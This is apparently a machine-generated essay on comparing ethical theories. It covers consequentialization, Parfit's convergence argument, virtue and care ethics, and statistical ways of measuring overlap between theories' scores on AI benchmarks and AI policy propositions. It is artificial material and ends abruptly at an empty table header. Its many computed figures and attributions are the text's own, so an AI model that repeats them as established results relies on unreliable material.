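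The claim that "every theory is really consequentialist" doesn't give an evaluator a good reason to drop Kant or Bentham, even if Portmore is right. The consequentialist copy of Kant's theory ranks outcomes by whether the agent treats people with respect, while Bentham ranks them by pleasure and pain. If she kept only Bentham, she would lose the verdict that Mara must not kill.

### Equal verdicts without equal theories

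Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist copy, which judges the same acts right, are the same theory in two notations, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) quotes Portmore's objection that moral theories are supposed to explain what makes acts right. Two theories can therefore agree about which acts are right and still be different theories, because they explain it differently.

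A theory and its consequentialist copy may disagree about the order of explanation. Ross argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. In the copy, it is wrong because the outcome is bad. Christopher Howard makes a related objection about killing. A Kantian would say that Mara must not kill the bystander because of his value as a person, but the copy seems to appeal to her self-indulgent wish to keep her own hands clean. Portmore replies that Mara owes the bystander respect, so she ought to prefer an outcome in which she doesn't kill him, and that is why killing him is wrong. This explanation still starts with the bystander, but it relies on a ranking of outcomes that a Kantian would think unnecessary.

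Different grounds can also matter when someone's beliefs change. A divine command theorist who thinks that God wants us to maximise pleasure will agree with Bentham about every act. But if she came to believe that God wanted cruelty instead, she would have to call it right, and Bentham would not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that conversion works in other directions. A Kantian could claim that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Hardly anyone would accept this as a reading of Kant, but it would give the same verdicts as Bentham's theory. So if conversion showed that Kant was a consequentialist, it would also show that Bentham was a Kantian.

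Whether a set should include both a theory and its copy depends on what the evaluator records. If she records only verdicts, the copy adds nothing and may give one view two votes. If she also grades reasoning, she can include both, because an answer that appeals to respect for the bystander shouldn't get full marks as reasoning about how outcomes rank. A copy can also help work out a theory's verdicts. The philosopher Seth Lazar converts his own deontological theory into one so that he can apply decision theory when an agent knows only the probabilities. An evaluator could use his method for the Kantian theory in her set without counting the copy as a separate entry.

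### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List propose a way to state exactly how ethical theories differ. For each theory, they specify which properties of the options matter in a given context and which combinations of those properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative.

They illustrate the need for this with an example from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is impolite to take the biggest piece of cake. A guest offered a big, a medium and a small piece may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small pieces are left, she has to take the small one. No ranking of the pieces fits this rule, because the medium piece would have to be as good as the small one in the first choice and worse in the second.

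We could avoid the problem by treating "medium piece next to a big one" and "medium piece next to a small one" as different options. But if we redescribe the options for every choice, no option appears twice, and we can find a ranking for any theory. Dietrich and List think this explains nothing. In their representation, the property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer, which depends on the other pieces. Schwarz, a philosopher who discusses their work, similarly points out that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of a biscuit.

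Mara's case shows how an evaluator might use the method. We assume that everyone's life is equally happy and that her choice has no further effects.

| Theory | What matters | How it matters | To prevent two murders | To prevent a million murders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthamite utilitarianism | Everyone's well-being | More is better | Mara must kill | Mara must kill |
| Minimising murder | Murders by anyone | Fewer is better | Mara must kill | Mara must kill |
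| Absolute deontology | Whether Mara kills, and everyone's well-being | Not killing outweighs any amount of well-being | Mara must not kill | Mara must not kill |
| Moderate deontology | Whether Mara kills, and everyone's well-being | Not killing outweighs well-being unless the stakes are enormous | Mara must not kill | Mara may kill |

The absolute and moderate deontologists agree about what matters and disagree only about how much it matters. The utilitarian and the person who wants to minimise murder care about different things, even though they give the same verdicts in the table. If Mara could save two people from an avalanche only by murdering someone else, the utilitarian would tell her to do it, but the person who wants to minimise murder would tell her not to, because deaths in an avalanche aren't murders. An evaluator who tested these two theories only on cases where every death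 is a murder could easily mistake one for the other.

Filling in such a table also helps clarify vague entries. "Care ethics" is hard to compare with "virtue ethics" until someone says whether the strength of a relationship matters in itself and whether it can outweigh a stranger's greater need.

The method doesn't settle how deep an explanation should go. A rule consequentialist and Ross might both list promises and harm as the properties that matter, and weigh them in the same way. Their entries would be identical, although their theories have different foundations. The evaluator could instead list "allowed by the rules with the best results" as the rule consequentialist's property, but she would have to describe the other theories at the same depth. She needs to decide whether she is comparing properties or foundations. If she cares about foundations, she probably needs to record both.

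### Kant, Rawls, Scanlon and Parfit's mountain

Kant, Rawls and Scanlon all ask which principles people could accept together. Rawls presented the choice behind the veil of ignorance as an interpretation of Kant's idea of autonomy. The people in Scanlon's theory know their own situations, unlike those behind the veil.

Theories that share these grounds can still reach different verdicts. In the ventilator case, Kant's test allowed several rules, Rawls's choosers might have tossed a coin, and Scanlon's theory favoured the woman with the better chance. A set with all three would lean towards one way of thinking about morality, but none of the three would be redundant.

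In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued for a much closer relation. He thought that the best versions of Kantianism, Scanlon's contractualism and rule consequentialism agree, and that their defenders have been climbing the same mountain from different sides. His argument, slightly simplified, starts from a revised version of Kant's test:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
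2. We can rationally will whatever we have sufficient reason to choose.
3. There are principles whose acceptance by everyone would make things go best, and everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose them.
4. Nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
5. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
6. Everyone therefore ought to follow the principles that would make things go best, which is what rule consequentialists believe.

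To include Scanlon's theory, Parfit argued that nobody could reasonably reject the best principles. Some people would have no sufficient reason to choose any given alternative, and their objections to it would be stronger than anyone's objections to the best principles.

Suppose I am stranded on one rock and five strangers on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Under the principle with the best results, he would save the five. Parfit thinks I could rationally choose this principle even though I would die, because the five lives are a strong enough reason. I could also rationally choose to be saved myself, since neither reason is decisive. But the five strangers couldn't rationally choose a principle that saves me, because they have both personal and impartial reasons against it. The principle of saving the five is therefore the only one that everyone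 could rationally choose.

Step 4 is open to doubt. An egoist would deny that I could rationally choose to die for strangers. The step also looks weaker if my daughter is on the rock, because many parents would think they had decisive reason to choose a principle that saved her. Parfit could answer that the best principles let parents put their own children first, but the rescuer is a stranger to her, so that permission doesn't apply.

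A deontologist may also object to how Parfit applies the test in step 1. Parfit doesn't let us choose principles on the grounds that certain acts are wrong, because the test is supposed to determine which acts are wrong, and the argument would otherwise be circular. But someone who thinks that Mara's killing would be wrong whatever principles people chose will say that Parfit has set aside the most important reason. This objector has no reason to think that wrongness depends on such a choice.

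Scanlon replied in "How I Am Not a Kantian", which Parfit published in the same work. Kant derived morality from what any rational agent must accept, whereas Scanlon relies on the reasons we have to live with others on terms they couldn't reasonably reject. Their tests also differ. I may have sufficient reason to give up my life for five people, but it doesn't follow that refusing would be unreasonable.

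Scanlon's own theory also reaches verdicts that rule consequentialists may reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station, getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do so however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience could justify leaving him there. Parfit urged Scanlon to drop his ban on adding up different people's complaints. That would bring the theories closer, but many people like Scanlon's theory because of the ban.

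In another reply, "Hiking the Range", Susan Wolf makes a broader objection. She values Kant's respect for people's autonomy and thinks Parfit's revisions lose it. Suppose a man could rationally agree to lose a leg so that a stranger can live, but refuses. Someone who respects his autonomy will care about his refusal as well as what he could rationally have agreed to. Wolf suspects that each tradition has noticed something important. She sees no need to combine them in one principle, and thinks they may not be converging on a single theory.

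Parfit's conclusion also leaves out act consequentialists, since they would still break the promise in Smart's island case, and it doesn't cover virtue ethics or care ethics. Kagan's distinction makes the agreement Parfit does find less surprising, because rule consequentialists were already deontologists about factors.

Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it applies to his revised versions of the theories. MoReBench-Theory contains Kantian deontology and Scanlonian contractualism without his revisions, so an evaluator couldn't use his argument to remove one of them. If she used the revised versions instead, one entry would cover their verdicts, but she could still ask a student to explain the three theories' different grounds.

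### Is virtue ethics one theory?

Nussbaum (1999), in *Virtue Ethics*, argues that virtue ethics is a misleading category. She thinks the usual contrast between virtue ethicists and Kantians or utilitarians is a mistake, because Kantians and utilitarians can also be interested in virtue and character, and many are. Kant wrote a *Doctrine of Virtue*, and Mill thought a good deal about how people form their characters.

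One could reply that "virtue ethics" means only those philosophers who reject both Kant and utilitarianism and go back to the Greeks. Nussbaum finds that they share little beyond attention to the formation of character, the nature of the passions, and choices over a whole life. Some mainly oppose utilitarianism. They think that there are many kinds of value, which can't be measured on one scale, and that reason should have a larger role in shaping our emotions. Others mainly oppose Kant. They think that philosophers rely too much on reason and should trust sentiment or tradition more.

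This difference could affect a verdict. Suppose a manager feels sorry for an employee who has stolen from the till to pay his rent. Someone who distrusts Kant might tell her to follow her sympathy and let him off. Someone who distrusts utilitarianism might tell her to examine that sympathy first, because she might feel less sorry for a worker she didn't like. Both could call their answer "what a virtuous person would do".

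Kagan's account partly supports the category. If virtue ethicists are those who evaluate character first and acts by reference to it, then writing about virtue doesn't make Kant one of them. For Kant, virtue is the strength to do one's duty, so duty comes first. But a consequentialist could also evaluate character first. Julia Driver, for example, thinks a virtue is a character trait that generally has good consequences. Evaluating character first therefore doesn't distinguish Aristotle from every consequentialist. We also have to ask what makes a trait a virtue, which for Aristotle is its place in a flourishing life.

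Nussbaum's objection works much better against a bare entry for "virtue ethics" than against a named version. Aristotelian virtue ethics, the version *MOREBENCH* lists, has its own account of why honesty is a virtue, and Hursthouse's criterion of right action gives it a way to reach verdicts. An evaluator who accepts Nussbaum's point could keep that version but should not report its verdict as the view of virtue ethicists in general. If sentiment matters in her cases, she may also want a version based on David Hume.

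### Care as a virtue or a relationship

Care ethics may belong to virtue ethics, a family that the set already includes. Michael Slote has defended an ethics of caring as a form of virtue ethics. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he argues that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. On this view, a father who ignores his crying child acts wrongly because he shows too little empathic concern for the child. Because Slote's criterion depends on the agent's motives, his theory looks like a virtue theory with one central virtue.

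Raja Halwani, in "Care Ethics and Virtue Ethics" (2003), treats care as one important virtue among several, and thinks practical wisdom should balance it with the others. This helps with a common objection to care ethics, that someone can care too much or care unjustly. A woman who gives up everything for a selfish husband may be very caring, but on Halwani's view she lacks proper regard for herself. A care ethicist could reach the same verdict by saying that a good caring relationship doesn't exploit either person.

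Virginia Held rejects both proposals. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), she argues that virtue ethicists focus on the dispositions of individuals, while care ethicists focus on relationships and on care as a practice. An old man who lives alone might have a different visiting aide every week. Each aide is kind, patient and attentive, but he never gets to know any of them. Held can say that something is wrong with his care, even if nobody involved has a vice. Slote could answer that managers with full empathy would have noticed the problem and changed the rota. But if the managers did notice and couldn't find aides who would stay, the care would still be poor even though their motives were beyond criticism.

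This example suggests that Held is right about the grounds. It shows less about verdicts on acts, because the managers may have done nothing wrong, and all three philosophers could agree that the managers should keep looking for aides who will stay. The difference matters more when an evaluator judges institutions, since a set of theories without Held's version might approve a care home because its staff are good people.

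In the ventilator case, merging the two theories could also remove the permission that care ethics gives the nurse to save her father. If care is only one of the virtues, as Halwani thinks, justice will probably outweigh it, and the nurse must give the ventilator to the woman. An evaluator who drops care ethics because she thinks virtue ethics already covers it should first check whether her version of virtue ethics still allows the nurse to choose her father.

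## Measuring overlap in the scores

An evaluator may expect care ethics and virtue ethics to disagree about a care home because of how they are defined, but she cannot tell from the definitions how often they will disagree in her own cases. She can measure this if she has scored the same cases under both theories. Her result will describe only the scores, since two theories can reach the same verdicts for different reasons.

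### From scores to correlations

The evaluator can proceed in four steps:

1. Score every theory on every case, using one scale.
2. Write each theory's scores as a row, and look for rows that are identical or never vary.
3. Calculate the correlation between every two rows.
4. For each high correlation, ask whether the theories, the cases or the scorers produced it.

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

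r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the scores that two theories give the same case, and x̄ and ȳ are each theory's average score. The value of r is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Two theories' scores can have a correlation of 1 even when the theories disagree about every policy. Suppose one theory scores four policies 3, 1, 3 and 1, and another scores them −1, −3, −1 and −3. Then r is 1, although the first theory supports every policy and the second opposes them all. The evaluator therefore has to compare the signs of the scores as well.

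The fourth step matters because each explanation calls for a different response. If the theories produce the overlap, one may be a clone, meaning its verdicts are so close to the other's that including both counts one view twice. If the cases produce it, she needs different cases, and if the scorers produce it, she needs to have the theories scored again.

### Eleven theories and fourteen propositions

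Khan and Prithula claim that their eleven theories preserve "orthogonality across ethical dimensions". In statistics, orthogonal variables are uncorrelated, so knowing a policy's score under one theory wouldn't help predict its score under another. Their summary table lets us test the claim in this sense because it scores all eleven theories on the same fourteen propositions about AI.

Eight propositions call for controls, such as a kill switch or a fund to retrain workers. Three come from industry: free access, self-regulation and open-source software. The last three are objections, for example that regulation will stifle innovation. Each theory gives each proposition one of seven codes, which Khan and Prithula suggest turning into numbers:

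| Code | Number |
|---|---|
| Direct support | +3 |
| Indirect support | +2 |
| Conditional support | +1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Questionable (conditionally against) | −1 |
| Indirectly against | −2 |
| Directly against | −3 |

These are the resulting rows for eight of the theories:

| Theory | Eight controls | Three industry proposals | Three objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 3, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
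| Pragmatism | 3, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Deontology | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | −3, −3, −3 |
| Ethics of care | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 1 | −3, −3, −3 |
| Rights-based ethics | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, −3, 1 | −3, −3, −3 |
| Social contract theory | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, −3, 1 | −3, −3, −3 |
| Rawlsian justice | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, −3, 1 | −3, −3, −3 |
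| Existentialist ethics | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

Utilitarianism and pragmatism have identical rows of scores, and so do rights-based ethics and social contract theory. An evaluator who used only these scores could drop one theory from each pair without losing any information. Existentialist ethics has an undefined correlation with every other theory, because its scores never vary and the formula would divide by zero.

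The correlations and counts for this set were calculated from the published codes, and Khan and Prithula do not report them. For utilitarianism and deontology, the sum of the products in the formula is 17.14, and the two sums of squares are 12.86 and 78.86. This gives r = 17.14 / √(12.86 × 78.86), or about 0.54. Deontology and rights-based ethics correlate at 0.92, and rights-based ethics and Rawlsian justice at 0.96.

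Without existentialist ethics, the remaining ten theories form 45 pairs. All 45 correlations are positive, and twelve are above 0.9. The lowest is 0.07, between natural law theory and environmental ethics, and few others are close to zero. The scores are therefore not orthogonal in the statistical sense.

Khan and Prithula could reply that they meant the theories' grounds. They describe the overlap within each family as intentional, citing Rawls and social contract theory, which both deal with fairness but reason about it differently. That is a reasonable defence of including both theories in a discussion, but it doesn't help someone who adds up the scores, because the different reasoning barely affects them. The scores for these two theories also correlate at 0.96.

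Fourteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the propositions were a random sample of AI policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.54 would run from about 0.01 to 0.83. They aren't a random sample, so even this wide interval may be too narrow.

### How the choice of cases produces overlap

Of the 88 scores for the eight controls, 87 are positive and one is neutral, so any two theories will seem to agree about most of the list. If all the propositions were like this, there would be little variation to correlate. But the list also contains three objections that seven of the eleven theories strongly oppose. The correlation between any two of these seven mostly reflects the gap in scores between the popular propositions and the unpopular ones.

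For example, deontology and the ethics of care correlate at 0.95 over all fourteen propositions, but at only 0.54 without the three objections. The correlation between deontology and Rawlsian justice also falls, from 0.87 to 0.60.

The objections are also odd things to score. "Regulated AI will stifle innovation" is a prediction, and a Kantian has no special reason to think it false. The explanation for deontology's −3 is that duties matter regardless of the speed of innovation. This is a reason to regulate even if the prediction is true, but not a reason to reject it. An evaluator could avoid the problem by scoring a policy instead, such as "The government should not regulate AI".

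Using only cases that divide the theories would create the opposite bias. If every case involved killing one person to save five, utilitarianism and deontology would look like complete opposites, although both condemn most murders, thefts and frauds. The correlation between two theories depends on the cases used to measure it, so she should report those cases along with it. To compare the theories in hospital decisions, she needs a fair sample of those decisions, including the easy ones. A few well-chosen hard cases are enough if she only wants to know whether the theories can give different verdicts.

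In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both sorts of test on the same AI models. They started with a small language model that tried to help with almost any request, and trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were harmful requests with answers that another model had revised to follow a written constitution. One constitution was consequentialist, one was deontological, one was based on virtue ethics, and a fourth required the model to defer to humans.

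The first test was HarmBench, a collection of requests for help with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and similar harms. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same responses to such requests. They found no significant difference in general safety between the consequentialist and deontological models when the training covered a broad range of harms.

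The second test asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements about ethical beliefs, including one about following moral rules without considering the consequences. The consequentialist models agreed more with utilitarian statements, and the deontological models with deontological ones. An evaluator who had used only the first test might have concluded that the choice of theory made little difference.

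The statements separated some theories better than others. The original model already tended to agree with the virtue ethics statements. One of these was about striving to develop honesty, courage and compassion, which a Kantian or a utilitarian could also agree with.

### How scorers produce overlap

Scorers can make two theories look alike by applying the same habits to both, and Khan and Prithula's scoring procedure includes one such habit. The scorer first looks for a direct match between the proposal and a statement in the theory. If there is none, she asks what the proposal would lead to, and then under what conditions it might lead to something the theory supports or opposes. When several answers are equally close, she chooses the one that fits the proposal's tone.

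A rights theorist or a care ethicist could support a proposal to "protect citizens by monitoring their messages" because it protects people, or oppose it because it invades their privacy. If the two readings are equally close, the rule favours support under both theories because the proposal sounds protective. If the same policy is described as "spying on citizens", both scores may become negative, and the two theories then agree because of the wording.

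The scores also measure how directly a theory bears on a proposal, which isn't the same as how strongly the theory favours it. A policy that would prevent a famine through a chain of effects might score only +2 on utilitarianism, while one that directly mentions a small increase in happiness might score +3. A correlation treats these scores as amounts of support, which the scoring rules don't justify.

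Random errors usually have the opposite effect from shared habits. If a tired scorer sometimes enters the wrong code, the rows become less alike and the correlation moves towards zero. A low correlation can reflect careless scoring, so it doesn't prove that two theories are distinct.

The best check is to score the same theories twice. Khan and Prithula happen to provide something close to this, because a second table explains each score and gives its code. The codes should match those in the summary table, but 60 of the 154 (about 39%) differ. Ten of these switch between support and opposition. For example, utilitarianism is coded as conditionally supporting all three objections in the summary table but conditionally opposing them in the explanations.

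The differences are large enough to change the conclusions about overlap:

| Pair | Summary table | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Utilitarianism and pragmatism | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rights-based ethics and social contract theory | 1.00 | 0.91 |

In the first set of scores, pragmatism repeats utilitarianism exactly, while deontology is fairly distinct from it. In the second, deontology is closer to utilitarianism than pragmatism is. Utilitarianism's two rows correlate at only 0.52, slightly less than utilitarianism and deontology do in the summary table. With scores this unstable, the evaluator can't tell which theories are clones.

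Some of the codes look like mistakes. The table records pragmatism as conditionally supporting the objection that regulation will stifle innovation. But the explanation given is that regulation must be flexible and responsive, which is a condition for accepting regulation. Khan and Prithula do present their scores as only one possible interpretation of the theories.

An evaluator can reduce these problems by asking different specialists to score different theories, without letting them see one another's scores. At least two people should score each theory. If two utilitarians agree with each other no more than they agree with a Kantian, the evaluator should clarify the version of utilitarianism or the cases before calculating anything else.

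### Five theories and three factors

Researchers can also ask ordinary people to do the scoring and see which questions they tend to answer the same way as each other question. The marketing scholars Eric Reidenbach and Donald Robin did this with the Multidimensional Ethics Scale. They began with 33 items from five theories: justice, deontology, utilitarianism, egoism and relativism. Each item was a pair of opposites, such as "fair" and "unfair", and respondents marked a point between them to judge what someone had done.

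In one of the stories, a new car keeps having transmission trouble. The dealer makes only minor adjustments until the one-year warranty runs out, then does a full repair and charges the owner for it. A respondent might rate the charge as very unfair, fairly acceptable in her culture, and a clear breach of an unspoken promise.

Reidenbach and Robin then used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. In "Toward the Development of a Multidimensional Scale for Improving Evaluations of Business Ethics" (1990), they reduced the 33 items to eight, in three groups:

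- **Moral equity.** Whether the act is fair, just, morally right and acceptable to one's family.
- **Relativism.** Whether it is traditionally and culturally acceptable.
- **Contractualism.** Whether it violates an unspoken promise or an unwritten contract.

The five theories did not correspond to five separate factors. "Fair" came from the justice items, but people used it in much the same way as "morally right". Neither utilitarianism nor egoism had its own factor. An evaluator who asks the public to rate acts under five headings may therefore get fewer than five independent answers.

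These results don't show that there are only three ethical theories, or that utilitarianism is a kind of fairness. Respondents may find it hard to judge from a short story whether an act produces the most good for everyone, and unclear ratings are less likely to form a factor. The contractualism factor may also be partly due to its wording, because "unspoken promise" and "unwritten contract" mean nearly the same thing. If Reidenbach and Robin had kept two near-synonyms for "useful to society", they might have found a utilitarian factor. The cases also give people little opportunity to separate these judgements. For example, a dealer who exploits a warranty seems unfair, breaks an implied promise and probably does more harm than good.

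### A shared skill or a shared theory

Some tests score how well someone reasons within a theory. Scores for two theories could then correlate highly even if the theories overlap little, because a person who is good at one kind of moral reasoning may be good at others. School marks in French and chemistry, for example, usually correlate even though the subjects are very different.

MoReBench-Theory is a test of this kind. Each theory has its own scenarios: ten in which an AI model advises a person, ten in which it acts on its own, and ten based on cases that experts chose from ethics literature, debates and news. Another model then checks the tested model's reasoning against the specialists' criteria.

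The test gave fourteen models these average scores out of 100:

| Theory | Intermediate reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

*MOREBENCH* reports that, for intermediate reasoning, the lead of the top two theories over the bottom two was statistically significant even after adjusting for some models being better overall. But a difference in averages doesn't show how strongly the scores are correlated. If every model scored ten points lower on contractarianism than on deontology, the averages would differ by ten points and the correlation would be 1.

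The correlation between Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism across the fourteen models is about 0.92, calculated from the published scores for final answers. Their shared idea of an agreement may not explain this, because all ten pairs of theories correlate at between 0.84 and 0.94. The highest correlation is between contractualism and utilitarianism. A shared theory is a poor explanation of that result, since Scanlon, unlike Bentham, refuses to add up small complaints.

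A general difference between the models explains more. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 have the two lowest overall scores, and without them the correlation between the two contract theories falls to about 0.77. These two models also gave the shortest final answers, averaging under 3,000 characters, while the other twelve averaged between 4,200 and 7,960. *MOREBENCH* warns that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria on tests of this kind. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 had the shortest answers of the other twelve and the highest overall score.

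The intermediate reasoning scores show a common cause more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 28 and 45 on the five theories in its intermediate reasoning, but between 67 and 77 in its final answers. For commercial models, researchers usually see only a generated summary of the reasoning. A summary that omits steps will lower all five scores, however well the model understands each theory.

One way to remove the general difference between models is to subtract each model's average over the five theories from its individual scores. The remainders show where a model scores above or below its own average. After this step, the correlation between the two contract theories drops from 0.92 to about −0.11. Subtracting an average pushes correlations down, since a model can't be above its own average on every theory. If the five scores were equally variable and otherwise unrelated, the expected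 correlation after subtraction would be −0.25. The observed correlation is slightly higher, but with fourteen models this is no real evidence of a special connection between the two theories.

In any case, these scores couldn't show that Scanlon's and Gauthier's theories reach the same verdicts, because the two theories have different scenarios and the graders assessed the models' reasoning. To find out whether one theory is a clone of the other, the evaluator would have to apply both to the same scenarios and compare what they require.

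The quality of the proposals can have a similar effect when evaluators use theories to judge possible solutions. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, specialists used a separate checklist for each of three theories to assess proposed solutions to moral dilemmas. Some solutions came from people and others from three AI models.

| Source of the proposal | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
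|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 88.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

GPT-5 scored highest and people lowest on all three checklists. This could mean that the theories agree about these proposals, or that clear and careful wording raises a proposal's score on any checklist. GPT-5's proposals also scored highest for how well they changed the terms of the dilemma, a quality that isn't specific to any ethical theory. The paper warns against comparing the theories' scores directly, because each checklist is different.

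### Scores that must add up to one

Some scoring systems prevent theories' scores from varying independently. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each moral case by three numbers that must add up to 1: α for consequentialism, β for virtue ethics and γ for deontology. A language model, DeepSeek V3, assigns the numbers according to how far each family of theories explains the decision.

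This is a sensible way to describe the relative importance of the theories in someone's reasoning. But if α rises by 0.2, β and γ together have to fall by 0.2. The same point follows from the covariance, which is positive when two scores tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Since α + β + γ is always 1, the sum never varies, and its covariance with α is zero:

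Var(α) + Cov(α, β) + Cov(α, γ) = 0

Unless α is the same in every case, its variance is positive, so at least one of the two covariances must be negative regardless of the theories' content. If the scores are equally variable, their correlations average −0.5 with three theories and −0.25 with five. The study mentioned earlier, in which a model divides 100 points among five theories, has the same limitation.

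Suppose an evaluator first rates how strongly each family bears on a case, from 0 to 12, and then converts the ratings into shares.

| Case | Ratings (consequentialism, virtue ethics, deontology) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A small favour for a neighbour | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A broken promise | 4, 4, 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A broken promise that costs many lives | 12, 4, 4 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |

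The first two cases have the same shares, although all three families are much more relevant to the second. Between the second and third, the share for deontology falls from 0.33 to 0.20, but the promise matters to a deontologist as much as before. If the evaluator wants to measure overlap, she should keep the original ratings, because she can't recover them from the shares.

Aijaz and colleagues also measure overlap in a way that doesn't depend on these three scores alone. They divide the families into fifteen subtheories, collect 30 cases for each, and train a program to identify the subtheory from a description of the case. They count two subtheories as overlapping if the program often mistakes one for the other. The program was right in 88.89% of cases and made the most errors on Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic virtue ethics, and on act and preference utilitarianism. It never confused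 divine command theory or Ross's duties with anything else.

The program's mistakes show which descriptions look alike, not which theories agree. A case about obeying God is easy to recognise, even if a Kantian would reach the same verdict. DeepSeek also wrote some of the cases from an explanation of the subtheory, so the program may partly have learned how DeepSeek writes about each one. The absence of confusion may also rest on very few examples, since the published accuracies all match a whole number of correct answers out of 90, which suggests 90 test cases, or about six for each subtheory.

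### Separating two moral tendencies

Psychologists faced an extreme version of the same problem in experiments with trolley cases. Suppose a participant must either push a man off a footbridge or let five people die, and the researcher counts pushing as utilitarian and refusing as deontological. A higher score on one then means an equally lower score on the other, so the two correlate at exactly −1, even if people's concern for consequences and their reluctance to cause harm are unrelated.

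Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski offered a solution in "Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations in Moral Decision Making" (2013). They used ten dilemmas, each in two versions. In the incongruent version, causing harm has better overall consequences, so the deontological and utilitarian inclinations conflict. In the congruent version, the harm does more damage than it prevents, so both inclinations count against it. For example, a police officer might torture a suspect to find a bomb that will kill hundreds of people (incongruent) or one that will only splash paint on a building (congruent).

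Their method, called process dissociation, uses the proportion of each kind of harm that a person rejects:

- U = rejection in congruent cases − rejection in incongruent cases
- D = rejection in incongruent cases / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person responds to the change in consequences, and D measures how strongly she rejects harm when the consequences don't decide her answer. Suppose Ana rejects 90% of the congruent harms and 45% of the incongruent ones. Her U is 0.45, and her D is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Ben rejects 60% and 45%, so his U is 0.15 and his D is 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53. A conventional test with only incongruent cases would give them the same score. Process dissociation suggests that both tendencies are stronger in Ana than in Ben.

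Conway and Gawronski found that U and D could change separately. When participants had to do another mental task at the same time, U fell but D didn't. Encouraging empathy for the victim raised only D.

The method can also change the explanation of a known difference. In "Gender Differences in Responses to Moral Dilemmas" (2015), Rebecca Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. On the conventional measure, men were more utilitarian than women by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). Process dissociation showed that women had a stronger D (d = 0.57), while men had only a slightly stronger U (d = 0.10). Most of the apparent difference in utilitarianism therefore came from women's stronger rejection of harm.

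Even these scores combine things that are separate in an ethical theory. In the dilemmas, rejecting harm always means not acting, so someone who simply prefers to do nothing will get a high D, although deontologists think that we sometimes have a duty to act. Gawronski and colleagues tried to correct this with the CNI model in "Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas" (2017). They wrote 24 dilemmas, with four versions of each of six situations, varying whether the benefits of acting are greater or smaller than the harms and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act.

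The model estimates three quantities. C is the probability that consequences determine a person's response. If they don't, N is the probability that the norm does. If neither does, I is the probability that she does nothing. When a norm forbids a beneficial act, the probability that she does it anyway is:

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.6, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.47. The other three versions have different formulas, so researchers can estimate C, N and I from the pattern of answers. By this model's estimates, a second mental task made people more inclined to do nothing but had no clear effect on their sensitivity to consequences. The apparently weaker utilitarian tendency in 2013 may have been a stronger preference for inaction.

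None of these quantities measures belief in an ethical theory. A person with a high U may never have heard of Bentham, and may care about consequences only when lives are at stake. A person with a high N follows norms, but may not do so from duty, as Kant would require. An evaluator can still borrow the design by varying consequences and duties separately across her cases. She can then see which of them changes a theory's score, and more easily recognise two theories that respond only to consequences.

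## How overlap changes a combined verdict

If two theories depend on the same considerations, an evaluator who averages their scores gives those considerations double weight. She may do this without noticing, because her choice of theories sets the weights before she scores anything.

### One proposal, several averages

One proposition Khan and Prithula score is that the AI industry should regulate itself to make sure people use AI ethically. In their summary table, eight theories support it to some degree and three oppose it outright.

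| Score | Theories |
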